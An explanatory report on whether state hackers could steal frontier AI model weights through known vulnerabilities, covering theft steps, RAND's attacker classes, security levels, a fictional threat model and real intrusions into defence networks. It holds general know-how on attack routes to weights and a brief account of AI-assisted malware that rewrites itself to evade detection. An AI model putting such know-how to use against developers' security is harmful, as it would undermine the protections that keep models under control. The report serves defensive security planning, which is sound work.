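# Can state hackers take frontier AI model weights through known vulnerabilities?

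## Model weights, known vulnerabilities and the steps of a theft

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell only access to the models. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious reason to want these files. They could try to steal them through software flaws that only the attacker knows about, but it takes fewer resources to use flaws that are already public and that the developer or one of its suppliers has not yet dealt with. Whether public flaws would be enough against a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable in the world, depends a good deal on ordinary software maintenance.

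### What the weights are and what a thief would gain

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that process their input through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and passes the results to the next layer. Developers set the weights by training the network on enormous amounts of data, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce them. Weights make up nearly all of a model's "parameters", the numbers it learns from data, so a model with a trillion parameters has about a trillion weights.

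The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers seldom publish the number of parameters in closed models, whose weights are not available for download, but open models give an idea of the scale. According to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the file is 5.6 terabytes. Storing the parameters less precisely, at one byte or half a byte each, reduces it to 2.8 or 1.4 terabytes, with some loss of quality. A file of any of these sizes fits on one large hard drive, but sending that much data out over a network takes time and may be visible in traffic records.

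The weights matter more to a thief than most other files at an AI company because so much money and work goes into them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, quotes Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that weights uniquely represent the result of the computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements used in training. In some cases, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Training a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

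A thief would also get a model that its developer no longer controls. A company that sells access can monitor how customers use the model, block accounts and filter dangerous requests, but the monitoring and filters run on its own servers and do not come with the stolen file. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Users can undo the safety training of open-weight models, which anyone may download, by training them a little further on harmful examples. No one can recall a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to be careful.

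How much of a lead a state would gain is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* refers to erasing "potentially years of technological advantage", but Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than one year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A state that can download a model some months behind the leaders would save those months by stealing the leading one. The gain may be larger than this gap suggests, since the comparison covers released models and an intruder inside a developer's network might reach an unreleased one. But a stolen model loses value as the developer trains its successors.

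The file is also of little use without the means to run it. A single running copy of a 2.8-terabyte model would need at least fourteen data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes of fast memory each just to hold the weights, and more memory for the computation. An intelligence service that wants the model for its own analysts or hackers would need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of users. The thief also needs software that matches the model's design. Moonshot published such software with the weights of Kimi K3, but a thief who took only the weights of a closed model would have to steal or rebuild it. The thief would also need engineers to make all this work, and would want the training code and data to build a successor. These requirements would stop many criminal groups, but they are a much smaller obstacle for a state with its own AI companies.

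### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something the system should prevent, such as reading another user's data or running commands on someone else's machine. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A patch is a change from the maker that removes the flaw.

Publicly reported flaws usually receive a number on an international public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The number consists of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2026-40217 is a flaw in LiteLLM, a "gateway" that passes a company's requests on to language models. Google's security researchers saw an intruder exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A CVE number identifies a flaw, but it does not mean that a patch exists or that anyone has installed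 it.

A known vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw, whether or not a fix exists. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the product's maker has released a fix, often before anyone else knows about it. The two terms overlap, though people often treat them as opposites. If news of an attack comes out on Monday and the maker releases a patch on Friday, the flaw is both a zero-day and publicly known until then.

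Known vulnerabilities leave a system exposed in four different situations, and the owner can do something different in each.

In the simplest case, a known vulnerability stays open because the owner has not installed an existing fix. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released a patch for several serious flaws. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) at the security company Wiz described their findings in *PHP2Shell* the same day. Some of the flaws let an outsider without an account run commands on a web server, and others leaked the contents of its memory. Attackers were trying to use them within days, Mint reported in *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI told companies that could not patch at once to take their websites offline, and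 government sites in Canada, Belgium, France and the Netherlands went offline for that reason. The patch was available from the first day, but owners still had to find every affected machine, test the new version and restart services that people were using.

When no patch exists yet, the owner can only reduce the exposure, by switching off the affected feature, restricting who can connect to the machine, or disconnecting it until one is released.

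A product may also be so old that its maker no longer supports it. The PHP flaws affected versions as old as 5.4, which the project stopped maintaining in 2015. Owners of unsupported software cannot count on a fix for the next flaw and will usually have to replace the software, which can take months if other systems depend on it.

Finally, a fix may be incomplete. In December 2021 the first patch for Log4j, a logging component used in a great many programs, left some configurations vulnerable. The remaining vulnerability received its own CVE number, and a second patch followed within days. An incomplete fix can easily mislead an owner, because the owner's records list the machine as patched.

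### The four steps of a theft

To steal weights over a network, an intruder has to do four things:

1. Get in. The intruder gains a foothold, a first point of control inside the victim's network. It might be a web server with a known flaw, an employee's account or a supplier's connection.
2. Move and gain privileges. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable. The intruder turns limited access into full control of it (privilege escalation) and goes on to other machines and accounts (lateral movement).
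3. Reach the weights. The intruder finds out where the developer stores or runs the model and obtains the right to read the files.
4. Copy them out. The intruder moves terabytes of data to a computer outside the victim's control, which security specialists call exfiltration.

A known flaw can help with any of the first three steps. The PHP flaws could give an outsider a foothold on a server that faces the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* describes Google's finding that intruders who already have a foothold may gain privileges by exploiting flaws in the software that routes requests to language models. The possibility that a known flaw could help an intruder reach the weights is an inference from the type of flaw. If software on a machine that holds the weights, or the keys that unlock them, had a bug that leaks the server's memory, an intruder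 could get them despite the access rules.

Copying the files out usually doesn't require a vulnerability. An intruder with permission to read the files and a connection to the outside can send them with ordinary tools. The obstacles are the size of the files, limits on the connection and any monitoring of it.

An intruder can also get in without exploiting a flaw. In the cases that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant studied, intruders most often used stolen cloud credentials, such as service account keys or access tokens, Help Net Security reports. Those intruders were criminals who resold access to AI models at the victims' expense. A state with more patience and money might choose another method, but it could also use stolen credentials. A developer that promptly patches every known flaw may therefore still be open to intruders with stolen credentials. Conversely, an unpatched flaw at the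 edge of the network does not by itself mean the weights will be stolen, because the intruder still has to complete the remaining steps and may have to try each of them several times without being noticed.

### Distillation

Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", though public debate often confuses the two. In September 2026 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that the companies had drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from the models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's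 awareness. According to the advisory, the companies used programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide the customer's identity and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. As the agencies describe them, the campaigns broke terms of use and evaded regional restrictions, but the companies sent questions to the models and collected the answers without copying a weight file. Distillation gives the student an imitation of some of the teacher's abilities, and patching servers does not prevent it.

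### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A year later, that finding needs qualifying because of a series of attacks on companies that host and run models for others.

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and three more in the first days of November. They connect the series to the resale of stolen access to AI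 models.

One of the nine comes close to a theft of weights. Fireworks AI, an American startup, runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October an intruder used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, attackers compromised an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks' first notice had not mentioned any exposure of models. On 9 November the company acknowledged that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese report on the same notice, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨,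 2026), refers explicitly to unfinished model weights. Press reports disagree on which of the two intrusions reached the models, and it is not clear that the attackers took complete copies.

An intruder probably broke into an AI hosting company in early October and gained access to the weights of customers' unfinished models. Fireworks attributes the intrusion to a criminal group seeking money. None of the published accounts says that the intruder used a known software flaw. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that anyone, including a state, has stolen the finished weights of a closed frontier model.

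That silence is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a theft secret, and the victim may not have noticed or may have told only its government. The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against a theft, since companies that already had the American models' weights would have had less reason to spend two years collecting the models' answers through resellers. But an intelligence service might well keep stolen weights from its own country's companies.

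## Choosing the adversary to defend against

Whether known vulnerabilities are enough to steal a developer's weights depends on the attacker. A lone hacker who finds a server fully patched will usually look for an easier victim, but an intelligence service that wants one particular file can come back a month later with another method. A developer therefore has to decide which attackers it means to stop before it can judge its defences. Security teams do this by threat modelling, which means working out what attackers could do to a system and which of those things to prevent.

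### Making a threat model

The Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* reduces threat modeling to four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that and, finally, whether it did a good enough job. To answer the first question, the team collects documents, interviews colleagues and draws data flow diagrams, with the most detail for risky areas such as logins.

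*Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, starts from the data that an organisation wants to protect. Aouad, writing for the security company IriusRisk, notes that this narrows the threat model, so the breakdown of a machine that does not hold the data is out of scope. This narrower scope suits a question about theft. A flaw in an AI company's public website matters only if an intruder could get from the website to the weights.

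For a frontier developer, the model comes down to five lists: assets, places, attackers, routes and acceptable losses.

The most obvious asset is the final weights. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that they can restart after a failure. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model, and there may be dozens of them. Encryption keys are also assets because a thief with an encrypted copy of the weights and the right key has the model, and a key is small enough to copy out of the network unnoticed. The remaining assets are the research code and the staff's know-how.

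The second list covers where each asset is. RAND considers five environments: training, research on trained models, the developer's own use, public access through a programming interface, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A real list also has to include backups and forgotten copies made for convenience.

To identify attack routes, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* suggests searching ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, for those that could work against each critical component. The team then checks its existing defences against each technique, and repeats the exercise periodically because the system changes.

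Teams tend to leave out the list of acceptable losses because people dislike writing down what they are prepared to lose. Without that list, every attack route looks equally urgent. A developer might accept the theft of a model it withdrew a year ago but not of an unreleased one, and it might decide that it lacks the means to stop some attackers.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Much of today's vocabulary for describing attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo and colleagues argued that weights deserve special protection. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" by what they can put into a single operation.

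| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
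| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

States have advantages over criminals beyond money. OC4 attackers have legal cover at home and can intercept communications, and OC5 attackers can use access that their agencies built up over decades. RAND put insiders in OC3 because it judged that stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and far more access than a syndicate does.

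The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A frontier developer should assume that it will face OC4. Whether it also faces OC5 depends on how badly some government wants its model. The developer can only guess at that, but it might ask its own government, whose agencies may know more about foreign priorities.

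### The routes and their ratings

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover conventional attacks on computers and accounts: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are gaining access to hard-to-reach networks and data (by wiretap, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting an employee.

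RAND (2024) kept an attack route on its list if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts knew of unpublished cases. To rate the routes, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. They gave estimates, commented on the resulting draft scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

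Each score stands for the chance that one operation of a given class succeeds by a given route. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80% and a 5 means more than 80%. The assumed victim is an average technology company with ordinary security, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. These are some of the scores:

| Route | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
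|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw, patch available | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaw, no complete patch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A single zero-day | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Existing flaw in machine-learning software | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
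| Bribery | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted employee | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a disconnected network | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the top two routes depend on known flaws by definition. Several others may involve them, including privilege escalation and attacks through suppliers. Flaws in machine-learning software may be public or newly discovered. RAND also lists devices outside the office as a route, and this too can involve known flaws. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, and a patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

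Criminals can exploit known flaws almost as well as states can. For flaws with a patch, the score is 4 for OC3 and 5 for both OC4 and OC5. The gap is wider for some other routes, such as planting an employee or getting past a guarded door. A criminal syndicate (OC3) has little chance at either, while a state that makes the operation a top priority (OC5) will probably manage both. Of the 38 routes, 13 score 4 or more for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5.

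These scores may overstate the risk to a frontier developer, whose security should be better than the average company's. But each score describes only one attempt. If an attack has an even chance of working and the attacker can make three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most here. RAND thought it prudent to assume that the scores might be too low, partly because the public never hears of most operations by well-resourced states.

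The scores also date from 2024, and attackers have since gained AI tools. Anthropic said in September 2026 that state-backed hackers and criminals increasingly used AI to carry out large parts of their attacks, with people often only supervising, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, allegedly built a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it was no longer flagged. If software can do work that used to need a team, a ten-person operation may now be closer to OC4 than its headcount suggests.

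### What the security levels are meant to stop

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. SL2 systems can likely stop most attacks by opportunistic professionals, SL3 systems crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 systems most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it describes as a system that one "could plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level describes likely results against a class of attacker, so a system that meets it could still be breached.

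RAND estimates the minimum set of measures, or benchmark, for each level, and each benchmark includes those below it. SL2 keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and a software interface that lets staff use the weights without copying them freely. It also requires two independent layers of defence, on the assumption that attackers may already have a zero-day or an insider's access. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

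In the benchmarks, patching is basic upkeep. RAND asks for "moderately frequent" software updates at SL1, "frequent" ones at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3. It sets no faster pace for SL4 or SL5, where the added protection comes from isolation, hardware and giving an attacker less software to attack. A developer that patches superbly and does nothing else would therefore fall short of SL3 and of the higher levels meant for defending against states.

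Some of the experts thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale has caught on despite this disagreement. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

### Protecting know-how

A developer can keep a weights file in one place and guard it, but not an idea that 50 researchers use every day. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, extends the framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. These ideas are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights are useful at once, but a stolen training method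 can improve several generations of models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

The later report lists 44 routes, six of them new. Most of the new routes are possible because people can talk about an idea or see it on a screen. The six include drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation, hiring a former employee, and reading over someone's shoulder. The twenty experts at the study's workshop were most worried about human intelligence, meaning spying through people. Unpatched software remains a danger, since a researcher's laptop may hold valuable insights even if it never holds weights, and researchers often work at home or while traveling.

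Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments, which limit each person to the insights their work requires, the most promising protection. The highest levels require cryptographic separation between teams, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work on the most sensitive ideas. These limits hamper research considerably, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They accept that a developer might aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

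### How a state would choose its route

A state that can use any route still has good reasons to use a known flaw, the first of which is price. Hacking toolkits such as Metasploit let even unskilled attackers test a system for a wide range of known flaws, whereas RAND estimates that a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The most expensive would use up a quarter of an OC4 operation's budget.

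Using a known flaw also reveals less about the attacker's tools and identity. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and if the victim notices, the maker will patch it and the attacker will lose a tool that might have worked against dozens of other targets. Anyone can use a public flaw, so an intrusion that starts with one and uses common tools leaves investigators little evidence of who was behind it. The NSA might suspect a foreign service, but a criminal group would be just as plausible until the intruder did something more distinctive.

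These reasons weaken as the target becomes more valuable. For an OC5 operation with a billion dollars, the most expensive zero-day costs 0.25% of the budget. Many agencies will already have the zero-days they need. RAND cites research that found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider discovering it. It also describes a Chinese law that requires people to disclose zero-days to the state before they tell the product's maker. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to have most flaws reported from China before a patch exists. A state with 50 zero-days can risk losing a few, and it can get past defences, such as monitoring software, that would stop an attacker with only one or two.

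Other routes need no software flaw. A bribed engineer may already have permission to read the weights, and a supplier may have a standing connection to the data centre. Someone who gets into a hotel room can swap an ordinary USB cable for one that gives remote control of the laptop. RAND says such a cable costs $180. But recruiting people takes time and can end in an arrest, and physical entry puts the state's agents on foreign soil. A service would probably try cheap, deniable methods first and keep these for a target that resists.

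Distillation is an alternative to stealing the weights. RAND gave it a 2 for OC4 in 2024, which now looks low as an estimate of what a determined country's companies can obtain. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in September 2026 that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and had significantly shortened their development times. But a state that wants the whole model would still have to get the weights.

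### Would closing every known flaw keep states out?

The best available evidence on whether state hackers mostly use known flaws comes from *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022). Its database, built from more than 500 technical reports, covers more than 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups, often working for states, that pursue chosen targets over long periods. Most of the campaigns used publicly known flaws, but this does not show that a developer without known flaws is safe from states.

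The researchers then asked how companies with different update habits would have fared against these campaigns. For five common Windows programs, including Microsoft Office, Acrobat Reader and Flash Player, they compared a company that installed every update on the day of its release with companies that waited one, three or seven months. The odds of a break-in were 4.9 times as high for a company that waited one month as for the immediate updater, and 9.1 times as high for one that waited three months. If the immediate updater had a 20% chance of a break-in (odds of one to four), for example, the chance would be about 55% with a one-month delay and about 69% with a three-month delay.

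If attacked, a hypothetical company that installed every update the moment it was released, without testing, would still have suffered a break-in 14% to 33% of the time, because some attackers struck before a patch existed. No real company could do better by updating alone.

The residual risk for model weights is probably higher than the study's estimate. The study covers only campaigns that were detected and reported, and zero-day attacks are harder to detect. It examined software on ordinary office computers, some of it since discontinued, like Flash, so its percentages do not carry over to an AI company's servers. It also measured the effect of updates, which do not protect against bribed employees or stolen passwords.

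RAND gives a lone professional with a few weeks and $10,000 a 60–80% chance of making progress through a flaw that the victim could have patched. A developer that leaves such flaws open therefore cannot claim to resist a state, whatever else it has done. Closing them forces a state to use a secret exploit, recruit someone or go through a supplier, all of which cost more or carry a greater risk of discovery. That may be enough to make an OC4 operation with a hundred other possible targets give up, but it will mostly just delay an OC5 operation.

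### A worked example

Merrow is a fictional AI developer with 2,000 staff, two data centres and a rented cloud. It trains its models in the northern data centre, serves customers from the southern one, and uses the cloud for research and busy periods. The figures below are invented, except RAND's scores.

Merrow's security team first lists the assets, which are the weights of the current model, the checkpoints of an unreleased successor, the keys that decrypt both, and the research code and know-how. The team then looks for every place that holds them and finds two unexpected problems. A research group copied a late checkpoint of the successor to cloud storage for an experiment and left it there, where 400 people can read it. The southern data centre has a remote-maintenance gateway with a published flaw, and the maker no longer supports the gateway. The team also counts 140 people with permission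 to read the weights directly.

Management decides to defend the weights, checkpoints and keys against OC4, and the code and know-how against OC3. It accepts in writing that an OC5 operation might succeed, because Merrow could not build SL5 protection and still serve its customers. It also accepts the risk that someone might steal models Merrow withdrew more than a year ago.

The team finds that nine routes share RAND's top score of 5 for OC4. They include patched flaws, zero-days, exposed credentials, suppliers and extra copies, so the team can't use the scores to decide what to do first. It tries a rough calculation instead, which assumes that an OC4 attacker has five independent ways into the network, each with a 50% chance of working, and, once inside, a 60% chance of reaching the weights and copying them out.

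- Today, the chance that at least one way in works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Multiplied by 60%, that gives a 58% chance of theft.
- If Merrow removes the old gateway, four ways in remain. The chance of entry is 94% and the chance of theft 56%.
- If Merrow leaves the gateway alone but makes the later steps harder, so that they succeed 20% of the time, the chance of theft is 19%.

The team removes the gateway first, even though by this calculation doing so is hardly worth the trouble. Disconnecting it takes a day, while securing the later steps will take months, and the gateway is open to far more people than the state attacker in the calculation. For a lone professional, patched flaws and social engineering are the only two routes that score 4, and Merrow can close the first almost completely. The calculation also assumes that the ways in are independent, which favors Merrow because a state that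 fails at one may learn something that helps with the next.

The team agrees on this order of work:

1. This week, disconnect the gateway and delete the stray checkpoint. Deleting the copy removes a target that every other route could have led to.
2. Within a month, give all staff hardware security keys, small devices that make stolen passwords much less useful. Cut the number of people who can read the weights from 140 to 25, and give the others an interface that runs the model without exposing the file.
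3. Within three months, set strict patching deadlines for the machines that hold the weights or keys, and for the ones that administer them, ahead of the rest of the network. Add a second, separate barrier in front of those machines, so that one zero-day is not enough, and limit how much data can leave.
4. Within a year, start an insider-threat programme and review the suppliers who can connect to either data centre.

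The cut to 25 readers causes the longest argument. RAND's experts were also split, with some insisting on a limit in the low tens and others calling such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Merrow's research director says the cut will slow experiments, and gets an exception for one team, provided its members work from dedicated machines.

The cloud is harder to protect, because Merrow cannot patch the provider's equipment or see who maintains it. The team decides to keep the successor's weights out of the cloud until the supplier review is finished. Until then, it will pay for extra capacity in the southern data centre. It will redo the threat model in three months, when the successor has finished training and there will be new copies to track down.

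## What intrusions into defence and industrial networks show

RAND's scores are expert estimates of what state hackers could do. The public record of state intrusions comes from companies outside AI, and defence contractors are the closest well-documented comparison. Like AI developers, they are private firms with technical secrets that foreign governments want. US agencies sometimes publish detailed advisories on how hackers got into them.

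Five facts about each intrusion bear on the danger to weights: who the intruders were, how they got in, whether the flaw they used was public and had a fix available at the time, how long they stayed, and what they took. The third is often the hardest to establish because it requires knowing both when the break-in happened and when the fix came out, and investigators frequently know only when the fix came out.

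### Three break-ins at defence companies

From at least January 2020 to February 2022, Russian state-sponsored hackers regularly attacked American "cleared" defence contractors, companies that the US government allows to handle classified information. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), written with the FBI and the NSA, describes victims of all sizes that worked on weapons, missiles, aircraft and intelligence systems.

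The hackers guessed passwords in bulk, reused stolen ones and sent employees emails with links to malicious sites. They also used at least three published flaws. One, in Fortinet's VPN software, gave them login details. They combined two others, in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, with stolen logins to run commands on the server.

Fortinet fixed its flaw in May 2019, before the period the agencies describe. Microsoft fixed the Exchange flaws in February and December 2020. The agencies describe all three flaws as known but do not date the individual break-ins, so some may have come before Microsoft's patches. The agencies also observed that when contractors patched, the hackers changed their methods and looked for another way in.

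In some networks the hackers kept their access for at least six months. Some of these intrusions involved no malware, and the hackers probably kept their access by logging in with valid accounts. When victims reset the passwords of accounts they knew were compromised, the hackers switched to others.

The hackers repeatedly took emails and documents. In 2021 they took hundreds of documents from one company about its products, its dealings with other countries, and internal personnel and legal matters. At another, they used the login of a "global administrator", who controls a company's whole Microsoft 365 service, to let an existing application read every SharePoint page, user profile and inbox. The stolen information was unclassified, though some of it was proprietary or subject to export controls. The agencies judged that it gave Russia significant insight into the development of US weapons.

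In the second case, several groups of hackers were probably inside the same defence company at once. CISA investigated there from November 2021 to January 2022 and described the intrusion in CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022), without naming a country. The case is easy to summarise as a break-in through Microsoft Exchange flaws, but the dates do not quite support that:

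- **Mid-January 2021.** Some of the hackers had access to the company's Exchange server. Within four hours they had searched mailboxes and used a compromised administrator account. CISA could not establish how they got in.
- **Early February.** They came back with the same account. Over three days they explored the network and gathered contract information from shared drives.
- **2 March.** Microsoft released patches for four Exchange flaws.
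- **Early March.** Hackers used those four flaws to install 17 web shells, small programs that let an outsider send commands to a server through a web page.
- **Late July to mid-October.** They copied out the remaining sensitive files with a tool that they had set up with this company's folder names and user logins.
- **Mid-January 2022.** Their access ended, a year after it began.

The entry and the first collection of files therefore came before the patch, so installing every update on the day of release would not have prevented them. Attackers elsewhere were already using the Exchange flaws in January 2021, before a patch was available, so the first entry may have been a zero-day attack. The hackers may equally have used a stolen password, since they had an administrator's account within hours. CISA gives no exact day for the web shells, so it is unclear whether the company could have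 prevented them by patching at once.

Patching after that would not have been enough. A patch closes the flaw but does not remove a web shell that is already installed, and CISA thinks the hackers kept their access mainly through legitimate logins. One of the accounts they used belonged to a former employee.

The aeronautical organisation in the third case is the clearest example of a break-in through known flaws. According to CISA's *Multiple Nation-State Threat Actors Exploit CVE-2022-47966 and CVE-2022-42475* (2023), hackers working for more than one government service got in by two routes. Some exploited a flaw in Zoho's help-desk program, ServiceDesk Plus, on a web server reachable from the internet. Others exploited a flaw in the organisation's Fortinet firewall and used a former contractor's administrator account, which the organisation had already disabled.

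Both flaws were public, and in each case the organisation had had roughly two months to install the fix. BeyondMachines, a security news site, dates Zoho's patch to November 2022 and Fortinet's to December. The break-in through the Zoho program came on 20 January 2023, and the connections through the firewall came in the first half of February. BeyondMachines also describes January attacks on the Fortinet flaw as zero-day attacks, which contradicts its own date for the patch.

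CISA's timeline shows how quickly hackers can turn a flaw in a web server into wide access. Within 14 hours of breaking into the server, they had created an administrator account on it and copied login details for the organisation's wider network from its memory. On 2 February they used one of those logins to enter the mail server and installed an attack tool on a domain controller, a machine that manages the accounts of a whole Windows network. Most of their tools were free or commercial products that anyone can download. They failed to get three files of login data out of the network, and an attack through the Log4j flaw did not work.

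The hackers were in the organisation's network from January and were still uploading files on 18 March, weeks after CISA's responders had started work. CISA could not tell whether they had read, changed or copied any proprietary information, partly because the organisation had not defined where its data was and had too little monitoring. The hackers had also deleted logs from several important servers. The firewall allowed every outgoing connection, and the organisation had not properly separated its internet-facing machines from its internal network.

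### Routers, firewalls and VPN gateways

The other government cases concern edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and VPN gateways between an organisation's network and the internet. In August 2025 the NSA and other agencies from 13 countries published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*. It covers hackers whose activity partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The agencies link them to at least three Chinese companies that provide services to China's military and Ministry of State Security. The victims include telecoms, government, transport, hotel and military networks, but the hackers concentrate on the large routers that carry telecoms traffic.

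The agencies write that the hackers have had "considerable success" exploiting published flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies list five flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, the oldest from 2018. They had seen no use of zero-days "to date".

That statement is limited, because the same agencies call the hackers' way in a critical information gap, and they cannot rule out a zero-day where they never found how a break-in began. Attackers had also exploited several of the five flaws before fixes existed, including two of the Cisco flaws in October 2023 and the Palo Alto flaw in April 2024. An intelligence service can wait for others to reveal a flaw, then use it against anyone who is slow to patch, without exposing a secret flaw of its own.

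The campaign has run since at least 2021. The agencies don't say how long the hackers typically stay in a network, but they describe long-term access with several ways back in. The hackers changed the routers' access rules, opened extra connections and disabled or deleted logs. Some broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs that the victim had noticed them.

The hackers took customer records, network diagrams, passwords and copies of the traffic passing through the routers. To hide the theft, they sent data out through points in the network that were already busy. The agencies think the stolen data can let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

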